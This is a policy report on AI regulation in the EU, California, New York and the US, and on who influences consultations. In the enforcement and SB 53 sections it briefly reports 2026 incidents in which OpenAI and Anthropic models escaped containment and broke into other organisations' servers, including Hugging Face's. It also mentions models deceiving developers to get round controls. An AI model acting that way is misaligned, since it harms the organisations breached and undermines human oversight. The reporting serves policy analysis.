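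### Who signed

The experts finished the code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. By August 1, about 26 companies had signed, according to Kroet (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signers to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and when the final version came out, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Apple and Hugging Face, both on the list for the providers' workshops, have not signed, nor have any of the leading Chinese developers.

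The Commission currently lists 21 full signers of the code. Six are large established businesses (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb), and two are the frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 13 are smaller developers, including Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI and Pleias. Not all 13 meet the EU's legal definition of a small company, which requires fewer than 250 employees, and the Commission doesn't publish the signers' sizes. None of the 21 works mainly in biology.

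An earlier list from the European Commission had 28 full signatories. Eight of them, all little-known organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and one new name has appeared. The Commission's page gives no reason. Some of the eight may not have provided a general-purpose model, in which case they had no duties that the code could help them meet.

Signers also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. A company like Pleias therefore has a regular place on the task force alongside Google, while Meta, which did not sign, has none.

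### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €10 million in annual sales could therefore be fined more than a year's sales, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

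The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit, whose size Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, is smaller than the policy teams of some companies the office oversees.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with all three chapters in another way.

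Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that not every provider received a request because officials had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Regular contact with officials may help a company avoid a formal request, though a company that has already answered the questions informally has less left to disclose.

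Although OpenAI and Anthropic attended the workshops and signed the code, the Commission is investigating them over incidents in 2026 in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

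Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably meets that description when a model gets into another company's servers.

A scientific panel that the Commission appointed in June 2026 contributed questions to the investigation. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, the two companies had to report every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the escape affected the EU, and what they had changed since. No fine appears to have followed so far.

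### Why biological models usually fall outside

On July 18, 2025, eight days after the code came out, the Commission published guidelines explaining which models count as general-purpose. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Officials first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that they raised it after a public consultation. The change spared some small developers. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, which is above the proposed threshold but below the final one. The guidelines also help companies that adapt other people's models, since such a company normally becomes a provider only if its changes take more than a third of the compute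 used to train the original.

Biological models usually fall outside the EU definition because they generate DNA or protein sequences instead of language or images. This excludes Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3, although both are well above 10²³ operations, the figure President Biden's 2023 order also used for biological models. The definition also excludes any model that does only a narrow range of tasks, however much compute it used. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech.

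Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not, depending on its "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. A model that reads DNA and also answers questions in English could be hard to classify. A chatbot specialised for biology, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, probably remains general-purpose because it is built to work in language.

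Developers of biological models therefore had little reason to spend ten months on the code. Their absence harmed them less than it might have in Washington in 2023, where the resulting rule applied to them directly.

### Biological risks from general models

The code covers biological dangers from general models but gives providers considerable freedom in how they measure and report them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, argues that this makes the results hard to compare. One lab might test whether novices do better with its model than with an internet search, while another might compare its model with the previous version. If both reported a small effect, the AI Office would not know which model was more dangerous.

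GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Providers would report in a standard format how much a model helps someone with biological work and how well its safeguards resist misuse. They would state in advance what they will do if tests show each level of dangerous ability. They would also monitor models after release and have a procedure for passing on reports of biological incidents.

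The fifth priority is to test the versions that companies offer only to approved users. GovAI finds that providers have concentrated on public releases, but a vetted laboratory may get a version that refuses fewer questions about pathogens. Testing the public chatbot would then reveal little about what an approved user, or someone with a stolen account, could do.

Standard tests would help outsiders check the labs' claims, but a poor standard could lock in a weak method for years. Some of the recommendations also need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code. Developers of biological models would have a stronger reason to take part in a revision than they had in the 2024 drafting, because they know how specialised tools work and could help design tests of a chatbot that uses them.

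## The California and New York frontier AI laws

Companies fought over California's and New York's AI laws largely in public. In 2024, start-ups and their investors campaigned against a California bill, SB 1047. Legislators narrowed it several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles it. State legislatures publish each draft of a bill and list who supports or opposes it, so it is easier than in Washington to compare what companies asked for with what they got.

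### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in early 2024 to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to ask whether their largest customers planned to train a covered model. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offence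 and 30% for later ones.

### The campaign against the bill

Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers to criticise the bill. So did more than 130 start-up founders, in a letter with the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counts more than 140 companies behind the letter, including some in healthcare and finance. The signatories wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

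Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should deal with such risks. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California also objected, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for "the little guy" and portrayed the bill as a way for the market leaders to keep out competitors. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. The start-ups had a better argument about open-weight models. A company that adapts Meta's models might have no duties under the bill, but it would suffer if Meta stopped publishing them for fear of liability.

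In one letter, start-ups claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim was exaggerated but had some basis, because company officers would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists several small companies among the bill's supporters, including Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers.

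### How the objections changed the text

Wiener and the committee answered many of the objections between June and August 2024.

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| The bill could reach start-ups | June: a covered model must also cost more than $100 million to train |
| Nobody can shut down copies of an open-weight model | June: the shutdown duty applies only to copies the developer controls |
| Developers would answer for models that others had altered | June: a company that adapts a model heavily enough becomes responsible for it |
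| Companies that adapt open models might face the full rules | August: no duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on adapting a model |
| Officers could face criminal charges | August: no more certification under penalty of perjury |
| A new regulator would have too much power | August: an existing agency takes over its main tasks |

An objection from the Chamber of Commerce made the bill stricter for some developers. An early draft exempted a model if its developer could give reasonable assurance, before training it, that it would not be dangerous. The Chamber complained that nobody could assess a model that did not exist yet. The committee removed the exemption, so every covered model would have had to follow the full rules.

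The $100 million test narrowed the bill the most. An earlier draft also covered models that used less compute but were expected to be as capable as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new test would exempt more models every year because computing keeps getting cheaper. If $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations one year and the price then halves, a model has to use more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applies. Better training methods would meanwhile make the exempt models more capable.

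The $10 million test for adapting a model would have made little difference at first, because the bill covered an adapted model only if it also used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of additional training. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $175 million, that much training would cost about $52 million, so anyone spending less than $10 million would already have been exempt. The test mainly protected start-ups against later decisions, since from 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute figure but could not have changed the $10 million.

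Wiener cited both cost thresholds to argue that the bill would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to Fortune (2024). The NVCA, the trade association for venture capital firms, still asked Newsom for a veto two weeks after the bill passed (NVCA, 2024).

### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic, a frontier lab, also won changes to SB 1047. In July 2024, it told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted companies to publish safety plans but decide for themselves what to put in them. Under its proposal, the state could act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a flaw in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

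*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists changes that met several of these requests. Calvin, who wrote it, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and removed a rule on uniform prices that start-ups had also criticised. But legislators kept the checks on cloud customers and did not grant Anthropic's request to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

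On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's new text was about halfway between the original and the version the company had wanted. Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

### The veto and the problem of small models

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

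The governor named no field in his veto message, but his description fits biological models well. For example, the protein design tool RFdiffusion used only about two millionths of the compute in SB 1047's threshold. His argument implies that a law should cover small developers of such models, the opposite of what the start-ups had campaigned for. The veto left both the start-ups and the frontier labs without new duties.

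Newsom's other argument, that rules should depend on how people use a model, is weaker for the most capable systems. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it. This is particularly true of open-weight models, including biological ones.

California Life Sciences, the trade association for the state's biotechnology companies, appears on the committee's list from June 2024 as opposed to SB 1047 unless amended. It is unclear what changes the association wanted. The bill covered any AI model above the thresholds, including one trained only on DNA, so the association had a reason to pay attention even though no known biological model came close to the thresholds.

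### The expert working group

Newsom responded to the bill's defeat by asking a group of experts for advice. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, accepted public comments for three weeks and issued the final report on June 17. A small developer could therefore respond without an invitation, although three weeks is not long for a company with no policy staff.

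The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the report at length. The experts favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

### SB 53

Wiener based the next bill partly on this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law sets two levels of duties, one for frontier developers and one for large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous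 year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Every three months, they normally send the state a confidential summary of the risks of models they use internally. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

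Shortly before the final vote, legislators had made deep cuts to the bill to meet the opposition's concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped mid-sized developers. Most of the other changes helped the largest companies at least as much. Legislators dropped independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. They also limited reporting of several kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

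The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted changes. They argued that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size" and quoted the experts' warning about small companies, but legislators kept the revenue test. In 2024, opponents had attacked SB 1047 for threatening start-ups, whereas these associations objected that SB 53 required too little of small developers, a view they said they had held all along.

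Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of technical requirements. The law also met several requests that legislators had refused in 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the removal of checks on cloud customers. But it left out the shared liability that Anthropic had proposed, and on that point it is closer to what Y Combinator wanted.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, one of the act's two main authors, later became the target of the AI industry's campaign spending. The original version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

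Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Hochul presented matching California as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. New York could have achieved a shared standard, which saves companies work, without cutting its fines so much.

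New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and remains stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Large developers must register with a new state office, and all frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public can't get these reports through the state's public records law. California also keeps its incident reports confidential, though it will publish anonymised annual summaries.

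New York opened its registration website on November 10, 2026, though the office that runs it made its first full-time hire only in September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would bring back something like the shutdown duty in SB 1047. The state's attorney general has since announced a unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

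Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but failed in December.

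President Trump can't repeal a state law, so his executive order of December 11, 2025 relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department. In it, he also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

None of this had displaced the California or New York law by mid-November 2026. California's had been in force since January, and New York was preparing to enforce its own.

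To avoid conflict with Washington, SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least about as strict as its own. The White House's secret August 2026 framework is unlikely to qualify, but the early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning might.

### What three companies would have to do

Suppose a frontier lab trains a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has $5 billion in revenue. It meets both tests in both states, so the full duties apply. A company that trained the same model but earned only $50 million would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but would not need a safety framework. If a company like Google owned this smaller company, the parent's revenue would count and the full duties would apply.

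A start-up that trains an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the threshold. California also counts the original training when it decides whether the result is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. The start-up therefore has no duties under SB 53, even if the model it adapts is very powerful.

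A company that builds biological models would normally be exempt for two reasons. Even a model as large as Evo 2 falls far below the compute threshold. SB 53 also covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A protein design tool would not meet this definition, however much compute its developer used. A large model of DNA from many species might meet it, since scientists can use it for many purposes, but lawyers could dispute what "broad" means.

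| Company | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Registration, safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Start-up adapting an open-weight model | None | Probably none |
| Developer of a model like Evo 2 | None | None |

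The later laws therefore did not address Newsom's point about small, specialised models. SB 53 is in one respect narrower than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, because it covers only general models, a requirement SB 1047 did not have. Both states treat help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk only when it comes from a frontier model. The California law acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that legislators may then need to pass another law.

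California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. A biology company could propose a better test than compute to the department, but it might prefer to stay exempt.

### Needless burdens or lost protections?

Some of the 2024 amendments removed requirements that made little sense. One required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, which they cannot do, and another required uniform prices, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Open-source developers and start-ups helped to expose such problems, which a closed meeting of frontier labs might have missed. However, as thezvi observed, limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls means that nobody has to be able to stop a dangerous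 open-weight model.

The later cuts are stronger evidence that legislators gave up real protections. By August 2024, cost thresholds had exempted nearly all start-ups from SB 1047, so dropping audits and lowering fines in 2025 did little for them directly and mainly helped companies that could easily have paid for an audit. Dropping audits also went against the working group's recommendation for independent evaluation.

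SB 53's narrower definition of an incident matters for cases like the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI models into Hugging Face's servers. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the breakout to California. SB 1047 would probably have required a report if the breakout had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

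Defenders of the compromise can reply that SB 1047 never protected anyone because it never became law. SB 53 was enacted, and it gives the state regular information about models that companies use only internally. No one can know whether Newsom would have signed a version with audits and higher fines.

Wider participation is also an unlikely cause of the 2025 cuts. The registered opponents of SB 53 were mostly trade associations, several of which represent the largest technology companies, and the committee's list of opponents includes no start-up or open-weight developer. Smaller companies and their investors had a much clearer influence in 2024, when legislators wrote the cost thresholds and the changes for open models.

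## Who is heard in consultations, and ways to widen participation

Like California's legislature, US federal agencies publish their draft rules, the comments they receive and the final text. Political scientists have used these records for decades to measure whose comments change a rule. Little of that research concerns AI, because there are few binding federal AI rules to study.

### Whose comments change a rule

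The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final text. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that agencies tended to move their drafts toward what businesses wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

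Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and describes later work as mostly supporting the 2006 result. Business comments can succeed for reasons other than regulatory capture. In one survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a regulated company is often well placed to supply.

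In a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, so a citation doesn't by itself show that a comment had influence. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps because a written reply helps to defend the rule in court.

These procedures did not apply to the White House's August 2026 framework because it is voluntary. Officials could write it without asking for public comments or explaining why they rejected any.

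### What commenters on AI tell agencies

Tran and colleagues also did their own study of 40 federal consultations on AI by ten agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They excluded duplicates, a few other types of document, and comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

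Businesses sent 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but they cited fewer sources than most. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

This is evidence against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. But a frontier lab can give officials its best data at a private meeting or under a testing agreement, and may prefer to do so to keep the data from competitors. A company describing its own model also has less need to cite anyone. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work, since 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55% of all self-citations.

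Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the consultations never led to one. They also excluded submissions shorter than two pages, which may have left out some of the smallest developers.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House science office held the largest American consultation on AI, asking for ideas for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national strategy. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted all 10,068 replies with a language model and read 45 of them closely.

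| Group | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 16 | 0.2% |
| Other technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 | 2.5% |
| Everyone else, including individuals, universities and trade associations | 9,318 | 92.6% |
| Off-topic or too vague to use | 485 | 4.8% |

Technology companies sent fewer than 3% of the comments, but the plan seems closer to their concerns than to those of individuals. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while the plan mainly reflected the private sector's interest in security, policy and development.

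The companies' comments may not have shaped the plan. In January 2025, before the consultation opened, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so the companies may simply have agreed with him. Many individuals also asked for things the administration was unlikely to consider. In one group of 463 comments, a common view was that AI companies had stolen copyrighted work, and some commenters wanted AI development to stop.

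A company's size also did not reliably predict what it asked for in its comments. Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and so did several venture capital firms on behalf of start-ups. The big companies wanted one set of rules for a national market, while the investors wanted to spare start-ups the cost of complying with fifty different sets. Commenters disagreed more about oversight. Microsoft and the business software company Workday supported voluntary standards from NIST, while Andreessen Horowitz warned against complex compliance rules. Anthropic was an exception in wanting the government to require tests for national security risks.

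However, Carvão and colleagues use "small" loosely. The five companies whose replies they read closely under that heading were Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Snowflake and Workday, all publicly traded, with thousands of employees. In the close reading, a developer with 50 staff is represented mostly by its investors. None of the 45 replies came from a company that mainly builds biological models. The nearest was Johnson & Johnson, which makes medicines and medical devices.

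Canada's government asked 28 experts for reports to guide a national AI strategy, then published a summary. Geist (2026), a law professor who had doubted the panel would be useful, found the reports candid. But he found that the summary left out many of their uncomfortable questions and presented hard choices as balanced ones.

### How companies influence policy outside consultations

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think tank experts, mostly in the United States, held in January and February 2024. The interviewers asked which methods of influence mattered most in AI policy. Interviewees named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, in 15 interviews. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13, funding and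 other ties to academia in 10, and the selective release of information in nine.

Only one interviewee mentioned overloading officials with information, which fits the later finding that companies don't fill their comments with research. An interviewee at a think tank thought the most important stage might be before anyone has written a draft. If agenda-setting matters most, a consultation on a finished draft comes too late to counter it.

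Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Their main worry was that rules would be too weak or would never appear, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. This helps correct the popular picture that large labs seek strict rules to keep out start-ups. But the sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews show which methods these experts worried about, but not how often companies used those methods or how often the methods succeeded.

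### What Britain's meeting records show

British ministers must publish their meetings with outside organisations. Democracy for Sale's *“Shocking” scale of Big Tech’s influence over Labour* found that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. Including meetings held by senior officials and meetings with the rest of the industry, the total was 161, or about six a week. In the next three months the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, held 15 meetings with seven large American companies or their representatives, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

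City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports a speech in which Kyle said "Yes I've met tech companies" and argued that such meetings deliver value for the public. We can't tell from the number of meetings whether he was right. Ministers might meet Microsoft because government systems run on its software, or because they want it to build a data centre.

The British technology department's official log for the last quarter of 2025 (DSIT, 2026) shows why raw totals can mislead. It lists ten entries on November 26 for Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, to discuss industry's reaction to the government's budget, including two with the same software company. Ten short calls about tax add more to a total than one long meeting about AI law. The log gives the purpose of an October meeting between OpenAI and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as AI regulation and infrastructure,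 but does not record what either side asked for.

Smaller and specialised organisations do appear in the log. Narayan met Cohere and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, and held a round table on regulation with mid-sized internet companies such as Reddit and Pinterest. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, attended a quarterly round table on engineering biology, though its purpose was to help companies grow.

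The rules also leave out political advisers, who can be influential but don't have to publish their meetings. Varun Chandra, an adviser in Keir Starmer's government, held private talks with American technology companies. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that it took 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm them.

### The US law on advisory committees

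The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to prevent one-sided advice to the US government. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes people from outside government to get advice or recommendations. Congress wrote it partly because it feared that industry panels were steering agencies in private.

An agency has to file a charter stating the committee's purpose. The committee's members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in relation to its task. The agency normally has to announce each meeting in the Federal Register, let the public attend, keep detailed minutes and make the committee's papers available. A federal official must call or approve each meeting. The agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but has to give a reason.

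The White House briefing of August 4, 2026 was probably not covered by the law. Government-wide rules exempt meetings held to exchange facts or information, and meetings where officials want each person's individual advice rather than a group recommendation. In August, officials presented a finished text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on an earlier draft, but if each company sent its own comments, that was individual advice. An agency can therefore consult ten companies separately and hear the same view from all of them without having to balance the list of those it consults.

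The September accord comes closer to creating an advisory committee because the signers agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The group would look much more like one if officials started asking it for joint recommendations. The government might still avoid the law on advisory committees, which lets the director of national intelligence exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. The current director, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The task force does not count as an advisory committee as long as all its members are federal officials.

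Balance is hard to enforce even when the law applies. The law sets no quotas, and judges have disagreed about whether they can assess a committee's balance. An agency could appoint one small developer to a committee of twenty and argue that it had represented small developers' views. It is easier to check whether a committee has held open meetings and published its papers. Those steps would have given other developers much of the information they had to get from leaks.

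### Ways to let more people in

The easiest remedy would be to publish the August framework without any secret parts, as a coalition of 28 organisations asked in September. The framework is seven pages long, so preparing a public version might take officials a few days. Every developer could then learn how a review works and plan for it. But people could influence the text only if officials released a draft and waited for replies, which would add at least several weeks.

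An open call would let companies apply for a place instead of waiting for an invitation. Officials would have to sort the applications, and would mostly hear from organisations that already follow government announcements. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied widely, partly because of how each government publicised its request. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the replies, companies 24% and non-profits 14%. Officials who want to hear from protein designers would therefore have to advertise where those designers will see it, such as through Rosetta Commons.

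Washington could publish a log of meetings, as Britain and Brussels do. This would take little extra work, because officials already keep calendars. The European Commission has published records of more than 30,000 high-level meetings since 2014. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) used these records to show that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the ten companies with the most meetings. The main weakness of a log is that it shows who had access without giving access to anyone else. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

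Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, suggest looking to industries such as tobacco for tactics that prevent capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists binding rules on contact between government and industry among these tactics. The comparison with tobacco is limited because AI officials often need a developer to explain an unreleased model, while a health ministry can write smoking rules without asking cigarette makers how a cigarette works.

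Separate sessions for small and domain-specific developers would give them time to raise problems that a frontier lab doesn't have. Three two-hour sessions with four officials would take 24 hours of staff time, plus preparation. Such sessions can easily become token gestures, like the late workshop for civil society groups in Brussels. To avoid this, officials would need to hold them before the first draft and publish what each group said so that the others could respond.

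Security clearances would let staff from smaller companies discuss the classified test of cyber capabilities. In the United States, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, the checks can take months, and the company may have to pay for secure premises. Only US citizens normally qualify, which excludes many AI researchers. Cleared staff can't tell uncleared colleagues what the test measures, so one clearance may be of little use in a company of 20 people. Clearances wouldn't improve access to the unclassified parts of the framework.

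Trade bodies save officials time by letting them hear from a hundred companies through one person. They also prepare their comments well. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. But interviewees told Wei and colleagues that larger members may have more control over an association's decisions. Officials give a lot of weight to industry consensus, and they may mistake the position of a few large members for one. A trade body made up only of small or open-weight developers would avoid this problem, but its members would have to pay for it.

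Governments could also pay people to take part in consultations. If a careful reply takes 60 hours and an hour costs $100, paying 50 small developers and public interest groups would cost $300,000. Meta spends about 20 times as much on federal lobbying in a typical quarter. California's utility regulator already runs such a scheme for groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and utility customers cover the cost. But if officials decide who gets the money, groups may hesitate to criticise them. Public money could also pay for lobbying that companies would have done anyway if any company can apply.

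Independent technical advice would help officials judge the participants they already hear from, though it wouldn't add new ones. It is also the most expensive remedy, because good AI engineers can earn far more in industry than in government. CAISSI's entire budget is $10 million a year. Outside academics cost less, but many have ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before strict AI rules. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies. Advisers could declare such ties at little cost.

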